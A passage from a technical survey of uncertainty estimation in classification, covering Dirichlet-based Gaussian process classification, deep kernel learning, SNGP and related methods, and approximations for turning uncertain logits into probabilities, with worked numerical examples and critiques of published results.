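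The label transformation does not, however, require training on the full data. Williams and colleagues point out that sparse GP regression can also use small batches, though this adds another approximation, and that they used the full data only to stay close to the original study. GPD's most secure advantage, which the reviewer suggested, is that it needs no optimisation when the kernel parameters are already known, while a variational GP still has to fit its approximate posterior.

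### How good are the probabilities in the repeat study?

The repeat study is more favourable to GPD on quality than on speed. GPD had a clearly lower log loss than the variational GP on EEG and MOCAP, and their log losses were within 0.01 of each other on the other five datasets. In a separate test on artificial data with 1,000 training points and up to 256 classes, the variational GP was more accurate than GPD above 64 classes.

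Williams and colleagues conclude that GPD and their own method are consistently the best calibrated, but some of their ECE figures are doubtful. On DRIVE, they report an accuracy of 0.99, a log loss of 0.02 and an ECE of 0.05 for GPD, which are inconsistent. At 99% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.01 to the ECE, so the rest must come from underconfidence, and the mean confidence can be at most 0.96. The log loss would then be at least 0.04, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The software may have used the midpoint of the top bin, 0.95, instead of the mean confidence in that bin. Log loss is the safer basis for comparison here.

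Their own method keeps GPD's basic idea but drops the log-normal approximation. It moves each label slightly towards the uniform vector. With two classes, for example, a label might become (0.995, 0.005). It then maps this vector to K − 1 real coordinates by taking log-ratios of the probabilities. All targets have the same noise variance, so one factorisation works for every coordinate. With two classes, the method is label regression with two symmetric targets, followed by a sigmoid.

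This simpler transformation gave results close to GPD's. With inducing points, its log loss was 0.26 on EEG (0.28 for GPD), 0.22 on MINIBOO (0.23 for GPD) and 0.16 on LETTER (0.12 for GPD). Both the amount of smoothing and GPD's a have to be tuned, because too little smoothing makes the model overconfident where classes overlap. The similar results suggest that the exact form of GPD's noise matters less than a well-chosen smoothing parameter.

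### Later uses with other kernels

Because GPD turns classification into regression, it can use any method that speeds up GP regression. Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, trains a neural network to produce a short list of features for each input and uses the inner product of two inputs' lists as the kernel. With p features, the largest matrix to factorise is p × p, regardless of the number of training examples. Using GPD's targets extends this method from regression to classification.

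On UCI classification datasets, this model had the best overall error rate and ECE and trained faster than a variational GP and a GP that uses only the nearest neighbours of each input. The exception was SUSY, where the nearest-neighbour GP made the best use of the 4 million training examples. The variational GP ran out of memory on SUSY and one other large dataset. The models use different kernels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Dirichlet targets.

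Johnson and colleagues use GPD for classification problems in engineering design, as part of a comparison between GPs and TabPFN. They chose GPD for its exact formulas. TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables, and it makes predictions for a new table without further training.

### The Dirichlet likelihood in Bayesian neural networks

Kapoor and colleagues moved the idea from Gaussian processes to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of one fitted set. They began by asking why these networks often predict better when the posterior distribution is raised to a power 1/T with T below 1, which makes it more concentrated. Bayes' rule gives no reason for this "cold posterior". This T acts during training, unlike the temperature in temperature scaling.

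Their explanation is that the usual softmax likelihood gives labels too little weight. If all probability vectors are equally plausible before a label arrives, the label gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 2 for the observed class and 1 for every other class. With 100 classes, the expected probability of the observed class is then 2/101, or about 2%. In practice the prior over the weights changes this figure, but nobody knows exactly how. Such doubt about the training labels makes little sense for carefully checked datasets such as CIFAR-10, where almost every label is right.

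Two methods can raise the expected probability of the observed class. A cold likelihood counts each label 1/T times, which raises the observed class's parameter to 1 + 1/T. GPD's Dirichlet model instead lowers the other classes' parameters to a. With 100 classes, T = 0.01 and a = 0.01 both give the observed class an expected probability of 50.5%.

Kapoor and colleagues show that the Dirichlet version is compatible with Bayes' rule. It is equivalent to the ordinary softmax likelihood combined with a prior that favours confident predictions only at the training inputs, but no particular class. The exact Dirichlet density is awkward to use because, for a below 1, it grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. They therefore used the Gaussian approximation from GPD, which was numerically much more stable. The network's logits replace the latent functions, and training becomes regression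 on the same targets with the same noise variances.

They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sampling the weights by adding random noise to gradient steps. With the softmax likelihood, accuracy was highest at T = 0.001. With the Dirichlet likelihood and a = 10⁻⁶, accuracy was nearly the same at all temperatures and close to the best at T = 1, so the cold posterior was no longer necessary.

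Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or flipped copies of training images, explains much of the original puzzle. In the usual procedure, each of K copies contributes only 1/K of a label's weight. If the network treats the copies as unrelated images, the likelihood of each is much weaker than it should be, and the network becomes underconfident on its training data. A cold posterior or a smaller value of a restores the lost weight. Kapoor and colleagues confirmed that more varied augmentation required lower temperatures.

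They also replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Tuning either a or the temperature improved on the standard softmax likelihood at every noise level. On Tiny ImageNet with many wrong labels, the Dirichlet likelihood was significantly better than the tuned temperature. The best value of a changed with the share of wrong labels, as it changes with class overlap in GPD.

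## How is a Gaussian-process layer attached to a deep network?

A Gaussian process (GP) bases its predictions on a kernel, and most kernels depend only on the distance between two inputs. For photographs, that usually means comparing pixels. Moving a cat three pixels to the left can change nearly every pixel without changing the class. In text, adding the word "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning. A GP on raw images or text therefore assigns high correlations to the wrong pairs of inputs.

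High dimensions make this worse. An image in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If these were independent with variance 1, the distance between two random images would average 78 with a standard deviation of 1, so all images would be about equally far apart. Real pixels are correlated, which spreads the distances out, but useful neighbours are still rare. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that most popular kernels can only adjust how smooth a function is. They cannot learn which features of an image matter, which deep networks do well.

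### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning applies a standard kernel to features that a network computes. If h(x) is the network's feature vector for an input x, the new kernel is

k_deep(x, x′) = k(h(x), h(x′)).

Two photographs of cats can be close together in the network's feature space even if their pixels differ. A prediction takes one pass through the network, followed by the usual GP formulas on the features.

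In 2007, Salakhutdinov and Hinton pretrained a network, then adjusted it together with the GP attached to it. In 2016, Calandra and colleagues dropped the pretraining and fitted the network's weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood, as if they were ordinary kernel parameters. That year, Wilson and colleagues made the method faster, named it deep kernel learning, and extended it to classification with stochastic variational inference.

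Training a network jointly with a GP by maximizing the marginal likelihood can, in some settings, overfit more than ordinary training. Many researchers expected the marginal likelihood to prevent overfitting, as it usually does for a kernel with a handful of parameters, but a network has thousands or millions of them. Ober and colleagues fitted a deep kernel with two hidden layers to 200 points on a curve, and the fit was jagged and very inaccurate outside the data. The same network without a GP, trained on squared error, overfitted less, and an ordinary GP gave a smooth curve. Experiments on tabular data, CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces confirmed that joint training can overfit more.

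Their explanation starts from the formula for the log marginal likelihood in regression,

−½ log|C + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant,

where |·| is the determinant. The first term penalises complexity and the second measures fit. Ober and colleagues prove that if training can rescale the kernel and the noise freely, the second term equals −N/2 at the optimum for every kernel, or −100 for their 200 points. Trained kernels then differ only in the first term, and a network can improve that term by making its inputs highly correlated. For two noise-free points with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which falls from 0.99 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. In the example with 200 points, the trained kernel did give almost all pairs of inputs a correlation near one.

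Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best scale for the kernel depends on the measured values, so the first term still contains a measure of fit. The two-point example supports this objection. If the scale is refitted each time ρ changes, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.99 lowers the penalty from −0.10 to −2.65 when both measurements are 1, but raises it from 0.10 to 2.65 when they are 1 and −1. High correlation therefore lowers the penalty only when the data are consistent with it. Otherwise, as Wilson and colleagues note, fitting an ordinary GP would always produce enormous length scales.

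The objection corrects the explanation for the overfitting that Ober and colleagues observed, but the overfitting still occurs. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise badly. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also warns of this overfitting on small datasets. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduces it, and that using a full probability distribution over the network's weights can avoid it but takes more computation. Wilson and colleagues add simpler options, such as pretraining the network and then freezing it. They also suggest maximising the probability of some of the training data given the rest, which helps most on small datasets.

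### Feature collapse

A deep kernel can fit the training data well and still be overconfident on inputs far from it. Suppose all training examples of class 1 lie at (2, 0) and all those of class 2 at (−2, 0). The first coordinate separates the classes, so a network may learn the feature h(x) = x₁ and discard the second. The input (2, 400) then has the same feature value as the training examples at (2, 0), and a GP that receives only this feature makes the same prediction for both, with the same confidence.

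van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this problem feature collapse and argue that the network needs a constraint to prevent it. Ordinary training provides none, because discarding information that does not help to predict the training labels has no effect on the loss.

### How SNGP limits distortion

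Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP limits how strongly the hidden layers of an ordinary network distort distances and replaces the output layer with an approximate GP.

The limit on distortion relies on residual blocks, the building blocks of ResNets and transformers. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between those inputs, with α below 1. One block then multiplies the distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. After L blocks,

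(1 − α)ᴸ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴸ × d(x, x′).

The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, the network can shrink distances to no less than 28% of their original size and stretch them by at most a factor of 3.1. With α = 0.95, the bounds guarantee almost nothing, since they allow distances to be multiplied by anything from 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 3,000.

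Spectral normalization controls α through the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, multiplies the whole matrix by c divided by the norm. For example, a matrix that scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. With c = 0.95, the two factors become 0.95 and about 0.16. One round of power iteration per training step estimates the norm accurately enough.

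The theorem also requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions. Most networks compress their inputs, so they cannot preserve distances exactly. A very tight bound would also push each block towards copying its input, so the network could not learn much. In their longer 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately and choose c on validation data.

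### The random-feature layer

An exact GP on the features would still need an N × N matrix. SNGP avoids it with random features, a list of D cosines whose inner products approximate the kernel:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) × cos(Wh(x) + b).

The entries of the matrix W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. W and b stay fixed during training. The kernel amplitude σ² is the prior variance of a logit.

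This works because the product of a cosine feature's values at two inputs, averaged over b, depends only on the difference between the inputs' feature vectors. Averaging over W as well gives the kernel σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2). With D = 1,024 features, the usual number in these experiments, the correlation between two distant inputs is zero plus or minus about 0.03. Liu and colleagues found that this approximation closely followed an exact GP on a one-dimensional regression problem, apart from small periodic ripples.

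Each class k has a learned vector of output weights βₖ, which together form the output matrix. For a new input x, the logit of class k has the mean

mₖ(x) = φ(x)ᵀβₖ.

The variance comes from a Laplace approximation to the distribution of the output weights:

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x), with P = I + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The precision matrix P adds up the evidence from all training examples, and qᵢ is the highest class probability that the network gives to example i. The algorithm has four steps:

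1. Update the hidden weights and the output matrix on small batches, using log loss and a penalty on large output weights.
2. After each update, shrink any hidden weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds c.
3. In the last pass through the training data, add each example's contribution to P.
4. Invert P once, then use the formulas for mₖ(x) and v(x) to make predictions.

Training therefore looks almost the same as for an ordinary network. The matrix to be inverted has about a million entries, however many training examples there are. At prediction time, the network runs once, and either sampling in the last layer or a short formula turns the uncertain logits into probabilities.

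The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) recommends resetting P at the start of each epoch (pass through the data). Without a reset, the exact sum would count every example again in each epoch, making the variance too small. For large tasks such as ImageNet, Liu and colleagues use a moving average over batches, which is less exact and needs its own settings.

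The weight qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) shrinks as the network becomes more confident. An example with q = 0.5 has weight 0.25, but one with q = 0.9999 has a weight of only about 0.0001, so 10,000 such examples count as much as four with q = 0.5. If a network has fitted its training labels with near certainty, the variance can therefore stay close to its prior value even in the middle of the training data.

### One variance for all classes

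A full Laplace approximation has a separate precision matrix for each class, with weights pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ), where pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for example i. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, these matrices would contain a billion entries. The 2022 version therefore uses the single matrix P for all classes on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the language task, so every logit gets the same variance.

The shared covariance is a lower bound on the separate ones, although Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. If an example has probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the separate weights are 0.09, 0.0475 and 0.0475, and the shared matrix uses 0.09 for all three. The weight for the top class is always the largest, so the shared matrix has the most precision and the least variance, and it understates the uncertainty about the logits of less likely classes.

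*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) simplifies the variance by dropping the weights qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), so it depends only on where the training inputs lie in feature space, as in GP regression.

### A two-dimensional example

This example again uses the two groups of training examples, with 100 of class 1 at (2, 0) and 100 of class 2 at (−2, 0). We assume that the hidden layers preserve both coordinates exactly and that the kernel's amplitude and length scale are both 1. One logit is enough for two classes. The table uses the exact kernel instead of random features.

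| Input | Mean logit | Variance | Average probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), in the data | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| (2, 1) | 2.04 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| (2, 2) | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| (2, 4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0), between the groups | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Away from the data, the mean logit returns to zero and the variance returns to its prior value of 1. An ordinary linear output layer with the same logit at (2, 0) would compute 1.68 × x₁, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.97 at (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, 400), because its confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between the classes. However, the GP layer needs the hidden layers to keep the second coordinate. If they collapse it, every input in the column above (2, 0) gets a mean of 3.36 and a variance of 0.24.

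Liu and colleagues demonstrated the same effects with 12-layer networks on a pair of ovals and a pair of half-moons in the plane. Ensembles of ordinary networks were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and were confident about a distant group of unfamiliar points. With a GP layer but no spectral normalization, uncertainty still mostly followed the boundary. SNGP's uncertainty resembled that of an exact GP on the raw coordinates, a method that works well in two dimensions.

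### The argument for distance awareness

Liu and colleagues support the design with an argument from decision theory. The training data contain no information about classes outside the training domain, so the classifier should protect itself against the worst case there. Under the Brier score, a prediction s has a worst-case loss of

1 + Σₖ sₖ² − 2 × minₖ sₖ,

because the worst outcome is the class with the lowest predicted probability. The uniform prediction makes the sum of squares as small as possible and the lowest probability as large as possible, so it is the best choice. With three classes its loss is 0.67, whereas (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) can lose 1.46. Log loss leads to the same prediction.

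Inside the training domain, the classifier should use what it has learned. If p(in) is the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, the minimax-optimal prediction, which has the lowest worst-case loss, is

p(y | x) = p(in) × p_learned(y | x) + (1 − p(in)) × 1/K.

For example, if the learned prediction is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and p(in) is 0.6, the best prediction is about (0.67, 0.16, 0.16). A classifier therefore needs to estimate p(in). Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier must be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data.

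This last step is plausible but not part of the proof. The formula shows that p(in) matters, but it doesn't require estimating p(in) with a distance. A separate model of how common each kind of input is might also work.

The formal definition of distance does not quite fit the method either. In 2020, Liu and colleagues defined it as the mean squared distance to all training inputs. In the two-dimensional example, this is 8 at the training inputs but only 4 at the empty midpoint between the groups, where the GP's variance is four times as high. The 2022 version uses the mean distance without squaring, which is 2 in both places. A GP's variance more closely follows the distance to the nearest training examples.

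The worst-case assumption is also stronger than most uses require. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it treats unfamiliar inputs as adversarial and all classes as entirely different in meaning. If a classifier trained on trucks receives a photograph of a pickup truck, a high probability for "truck" is more useful than a uniform prediction. Liu and colleagues also recommend using distance from the class boundary, not from the training data, to find ambiguous cases when new inputs resemble the training inputs.

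The remaining assumption is that distance between inputs reflects difference in meaning. Spectral normalization acts on numerical distance, which for images is pixel distance, and reliance on pixel distance is why GPs on raw images failed. Liu and colleagues argue that a bound on numerical distance still implies a looser bound on differences in meaning, provided the two do not diverge without limit. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, add that the network can still rearrange its inputs to some extent, and that training encourages it to make distances meaningful because this improves its predictions.

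Some of the evidence does not fit this reply well. Liu and colleagues also measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of the features in each direction. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, this distance should be larger for photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) than for CIFAR-100 images. It was larger in 76% of comparisons for an ordinary network but in only 53% for SNGP, where chance would give 50%. They suspect that the GP layer leads the network to preserve background details that obscure the difference. Subtracting the distance to the centre of all training images raised SNGP's figure to 71%.

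### The results of 2020 and 2022

The main experiments used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and the language model BERT for CLINC, a collection of chatbot requests in 150 categories. A smaller network identified ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences. The next table shows the ECE reported in the 2022 paper. "GP layer only" means SNGP without spectral normalization. The ensembles average several separately trained ordinary networks.

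| Dataset | Ordinary network | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| CLINC | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Bacteria | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

SNGP was about as accurate as the ordinary network, for example 80.3% against 80.4% on CIFAR-100 and 76.1% against 76.2% on ImageNet. Its log loss was much lower than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-100 (0.76 against 0.94) but only slightly lower on ImageNet (0.93 against 0.94). In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-100 prediction, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary network and 42 for an ensemble of ten.

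Part of the calibration gain may come from tuning on held-out data. Liu and colleagues chose the kernel amplitude by minimizing log loss on a validation set, and they note that it acts much like a temperature. The chosen values ranged from 20 on CIFAR-10 to 0.001 on the bacteria data. None of the ordinary networks in the comparison used temperature scaling, which had greatly lowered the ECE of another CIFAR-100 network in 2017. The table therefore shows that SNGP improves on an uncorrected network, but it doesn't compare SNGP with temperature scaling.

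This objection applies less to results on unfamiliar inputs, because the amplitude has little effect on how a model ranks inputs. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble |
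|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CLINC and other requests | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Known and unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

SNGP helped most with detecting chatbot requests outside the known categories and images of house numbers. It hardly helped to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, two similar collections of images of everyday objects and animals. Separating such similar datasets is harder and often more realistic, and the ensemble did it best.

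SNGP uses a single set of hidden weights, so its variance does not include uncertainty about the features. Averaging the predictions of several SNGP networks captures some of that uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, such an ensemble had a log loss of 0.635, compared with 0.674 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the SNGP ensemble had the best accuracy and log loss, but its ECE was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP.

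### Does spectral normalization matter?

The two SNGP papers differ on how much spectral normalization adds to the GP layer. In the 2020 paper, it lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.064 to 0.025. In the 2022 paper, it lowered the ECE only from 0.034 to 0.030, about as much as the ECE varies between training runs, and it made no difference on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the 2020 formulas contain no kernel amplitude. Once the amplitude was tuned for each model, the GP layer alone may have been enough to correct the confidence on images.

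The theorem also doesn't cover the image experiments. Its lower bound on distances requires α below 1, but Liu and colleagues set c to 6 for all their image networks and to 10 for the bacteria. They explain that tighter bounds on convolutional layers reduce accuracy, that their software controls the norm of these layers only roughly, and that other components such as batch normalisation rescale the signals anyway.

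In BERT, they normalized only one layer near the output, with c = 0.95, because the pretrained features already preserved distance well and constraining the other layers might do harm. That layer has no residual connection, so the lower bound does not apply to it. Yet spectral normalization helped most on CLINC and the bacteria dataset, and the theorem's guarantee does not explain the improvement on either. Limiting how far the network can stretch distances may be useful even without the lower bound.

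Other experiments with spectral normalization had mixed results. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) found that it consistently improved detection of unfamiliar images in a small LeNet trained on handwritten digits. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) found that normalizing only the first seven layers of a ResNet could make detection worse than no normalization. Neither study used a GP layer, so they don't test the role of spectral normalization in SNGP.

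Data augmentation can serve a similar purpose by showing the network which changes matter. AugMix trains on distorted copies of each image, which teaches the network to ignore distortions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the ECE of the model with only a GP layer from 0.100 to 0.028, and that of SNGP from 0.099 to 0.026. AugMix therefore lowered ECE far more than spectral normalization did. But it also lowered the ECE of the ordinary network, from 0.153 to 0.035. Good augmentations are also harder to design for data such as DNA sequences.

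### DUE and last-layer Laplace

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, also places a GP on a network with spectral normalization. Its GP uses inducing points in feature space instead of random cosines, and training maximizes the variational bound of Hensman and colleagues. The model trains from scratch. DUE separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers better than the other methods that need only one pass through a network.

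SNGP scales easily to many classes, whereas Liu and colleagues consider variational GPs too computationally demanding for a task such as ImageNet. In their one-dimensional regression example, a variational GP did not return to its prior mean far from the data, because its predictions there depended on the inducing points. They add that newer variational methods might fix this.

Last-layer Laplace requires the fewest changes. It keeps a trained network and fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights of its existing output layer. It uses SNGP's formulas, with the ordinary features h(x) in place of the cosines φ(x), so the user doesn't need to retrain the network and only needs a pass through the training data to compute the precision matrix.

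Cosine features are bounded, so the variance cannot exceed a fixed value even far from the data. The features of a ReLU network usually grow in proportion to the distance r from the data, and the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow with them. If the mean is 2r and the standard deviation is r, the average probability approaches 0.977 as r grows, which is the probability that such a logit is positive. Last-layer Laplace therefore keeps the confidence from approaching 1, which fixes the fault of ReLU networks described earlier, but the prediction does not return to 0.5.

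A Gaussian-process layer on a deep network can also be too confident in gaps between groups of training data. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, studied regression with a Bayesian last layer on learned features and found that the usual training can drastically underestimate uncertainty there. The proposed remedy trains the features with several auxiliary outputs that must fit the data but differ from one another away from it, so that the features can express more than one plausible function in a gap.

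### Later variants

SNGP's variance reflects how much training data lies nearby, so it doesn't capture annotators' disagreement about familiar inputs. ImageNet, for example, has about 100 dog breeds, and even careful people confuse some of them. HetSNGP (Fortuin et al.) adds a second source of randomness to the logits. The covariance of this noise depends on the input and can link classes, so the model can learn that two similar breeds are often mislabelled as each other. The GP layer still makes predictions more uncertain away from the training data. HetSNGP generally kept SNGP's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs and did better on some datasets with both label noise and unfamiliar images, including corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

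Recent work has also returned to fitting deep kernels with exact formulas. Stephenson's 2026 neural feature maps are one example, and with GPD's regression targets they need no Laplace approximation for classification. Gillis and Trappenberg list another alternative, variational Bayesian last layers (2024), which learn a distribution over the output weights during training and also predict in one pass.

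## How can uncertain logits become probabilities without sampling?

SNGP and last-layer Laplace return a Gaussian over the logits of each input, with a mean mₖ and a variance vₖ for each class k. The predicted probability of each class is its softmax value averaged over that Gaussian. This average has no closed form, and with more than two classes it is an integral over all the logits at once.

### What sampling costs

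Classifiers usually turn uncertain logits into probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the softmax over many random draws of the logits. GPD also does this. In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), one draw gives an object a 70% probability of class 1 and another gives 40%. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026), which applies a variant of SNGP to particle accelerators, still uses Monte Carlo sampling for its predictions.

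The sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. If a two-class logit has mean 2 and variance 4, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.25 across draws. The average of 100 draws is typically off by 0.025, and the average of 1,000 draws by 0.008.

With S draws and K classes, the softmax step requires on the order of S × K operations. If the logits are correlated, the software must also factorise a K × K covariance matrix, which requires on the order of K³ operations. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, that matrix would have ten billion entries.

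Measurements of sampling's share of the computing time differ widely. In *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020) timed a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set. The network itself took 0.45 seconds, and drawing 1,000 samples per image took 8.2 seconds, or 95% of the total. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig measured a share of only 6 to 8% for 1,000 samples on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, using a diagonal covariance, which needs no factorisation. Sampling therefore adds little time for a large image network with a simple covariance, but it is a serious burden for small devices or full covariance matrices.

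### The mean-field approximation

The two-class integral has a well-known approximation, called the probit approximation:

average of sigmoid(a) ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The approximation relies on the normal cumulative function Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Φ has almost the same shape as the sigmoid if its input is rescaled by √(π/8), and its average under a Gaussian has an exact formula. For a logit with mean 2 and variance 4, the approximation gives a probability of 0.777, and the exact average is 0.775.

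Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, extend this to more classes, using steps that Daunizeau had published in 2017. They first write the softmax in terms of differences between logits:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(aₖ − aᵢ))), with the sum over all other classes i.

Because exp(−x) = 1/sigmoid(x) − 1, this expression contains one sigmoid for each rival class. The mean-field step replaces each sigmoid with its own average, and the probit approximation supplies that average. The fullest version uses the variance of each difference, vₖ + vᵢ minus twice the covariance. The simplest ignores the rivals' variances and divides all the mean logits by

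Tₖ = √(1 + πvₖ/8)

before computing the softmax for class k. This is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input and the class. The results no longer sum exactly to one, so a last step rescales them. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) also applies the probit approximation to each class and rescales.

Suppose two independent logits have means 2 and −2 and a variance of 4 each. The softmax of the means gives the first class a probability of 0.98, but the correct average probability is 0.88. The simplest approximation gives 0.92 because it leaves out half of the variance of the difference between the logits. The version that includes both variances gives 0.88.

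On ImageNet, the simplest version lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.030 to 0.009, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.021. Its log loss was 0.91, nearly the same as the 0.92 for temperature scaling. The fuller versions had an ECE of 0.012, although they approximate the integral better in the two-class example. Lu and colleagues tuned a temperature for the logits and a scale for the variances on held-out data, which can compensate for a variance that a formula leaves out.

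### The Laplace bridge

The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single probability vector. In 1998 David MacKay showed that a Dirichlet distribution looks much more like a Gaussian when it is expressed in logits. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) inverted his approximation to get from a Gaussian back to a Dirichlet, and Hobbhahn and colleagues applied it to neural networks:

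αₖ = (1/vₖ) × (1 − 2/K + exp(mₖ)/K² × Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

For example, three logits with means (−0.37, −0.37, 0.73) and variances (0.30, 0.30, 0.19) become Dir(2, 2, 6). The formula needs about K operations for K classes and was roughly 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses it to certify faster that small changes to an input will not change the predicted class.

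Doubling all three variances gives Dir(1, 1, 3), which is wider but has the same mean, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). In general, multiplying every variance by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged. The average prediction therefore stays equally confident when the logits become more uncertain, although it should become more cautious.

The Laplace bridge also works poorly when many classes have similar variances. Suppose 100 classes share one variance, the top logit has mean 8 and the others have mean 0. The softmax of the means gives the top class a probability of 0.97, but the bridge gives it 0.24, however small the variance is. The term 1 − 2/K acts almost like real evidence for each of the 99 other classes, and together they outweigh the top class. In a true Dirichlet distribution, the logits of unlikely classes vary far more than the top logit, so equal variances do not fit the formula.

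This probably explains part of the underconfidence that Hobbhahn and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. The bridge's mean confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for sampling, and the network's accuracy was 77%. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a version that first rescales the logits by their total variance, which lets the variance affect the mean. On CIFAR-10 its ECE was still 0.593, compared with 0.010 for 1,000 samples and 0.012 for the mean-field approximation. However, the documentation of the software library *laplax* (2025) describes the bridge as often the best calibrated option when variances are large.

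### Why the exponential has to go

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig change the classifier so that the average becomes easier to compute. The softmax exponentiates the logits before normalising them, and the average of exp(a) is the log-normal mean used in GPD, exp(m + v/2). It is therefore tempting to average each exponential separately and then normalise:

pₖ ≈ exp(mₖ + vₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ + vⱼ/2).

If all classes have the same variance v, the factor exp(v/2) appears in every term and cancels, leaving the softmax of the means, as if the logits were certain. For two classes with means of 2 and −2, the formula gives the first a probability of 0.98 whether the shared variance is 0, 4 or 100. SNGP gives all classes the same variance, so this formula would discard the uncertainty that its GP layer computes.

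Unequal variances can make the error worse. If the first logit has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, both terms equal exp(2.5), and each class gets a probability of 0.5. The correct average for the first class is 0.86 if the logits are independent. The exponential has no upper limit, so a few very large draws dominate the average for an uncertain class and make its probability too high.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the sum of the exponentials grew into the billions during ordinary training, where the approximation breaks down. Penalising large values stabilised the sum, but the variances from the Laplace approximation then became nearly equal, so the uncertainty cancelled in this case too.

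### Averaging one class at a time

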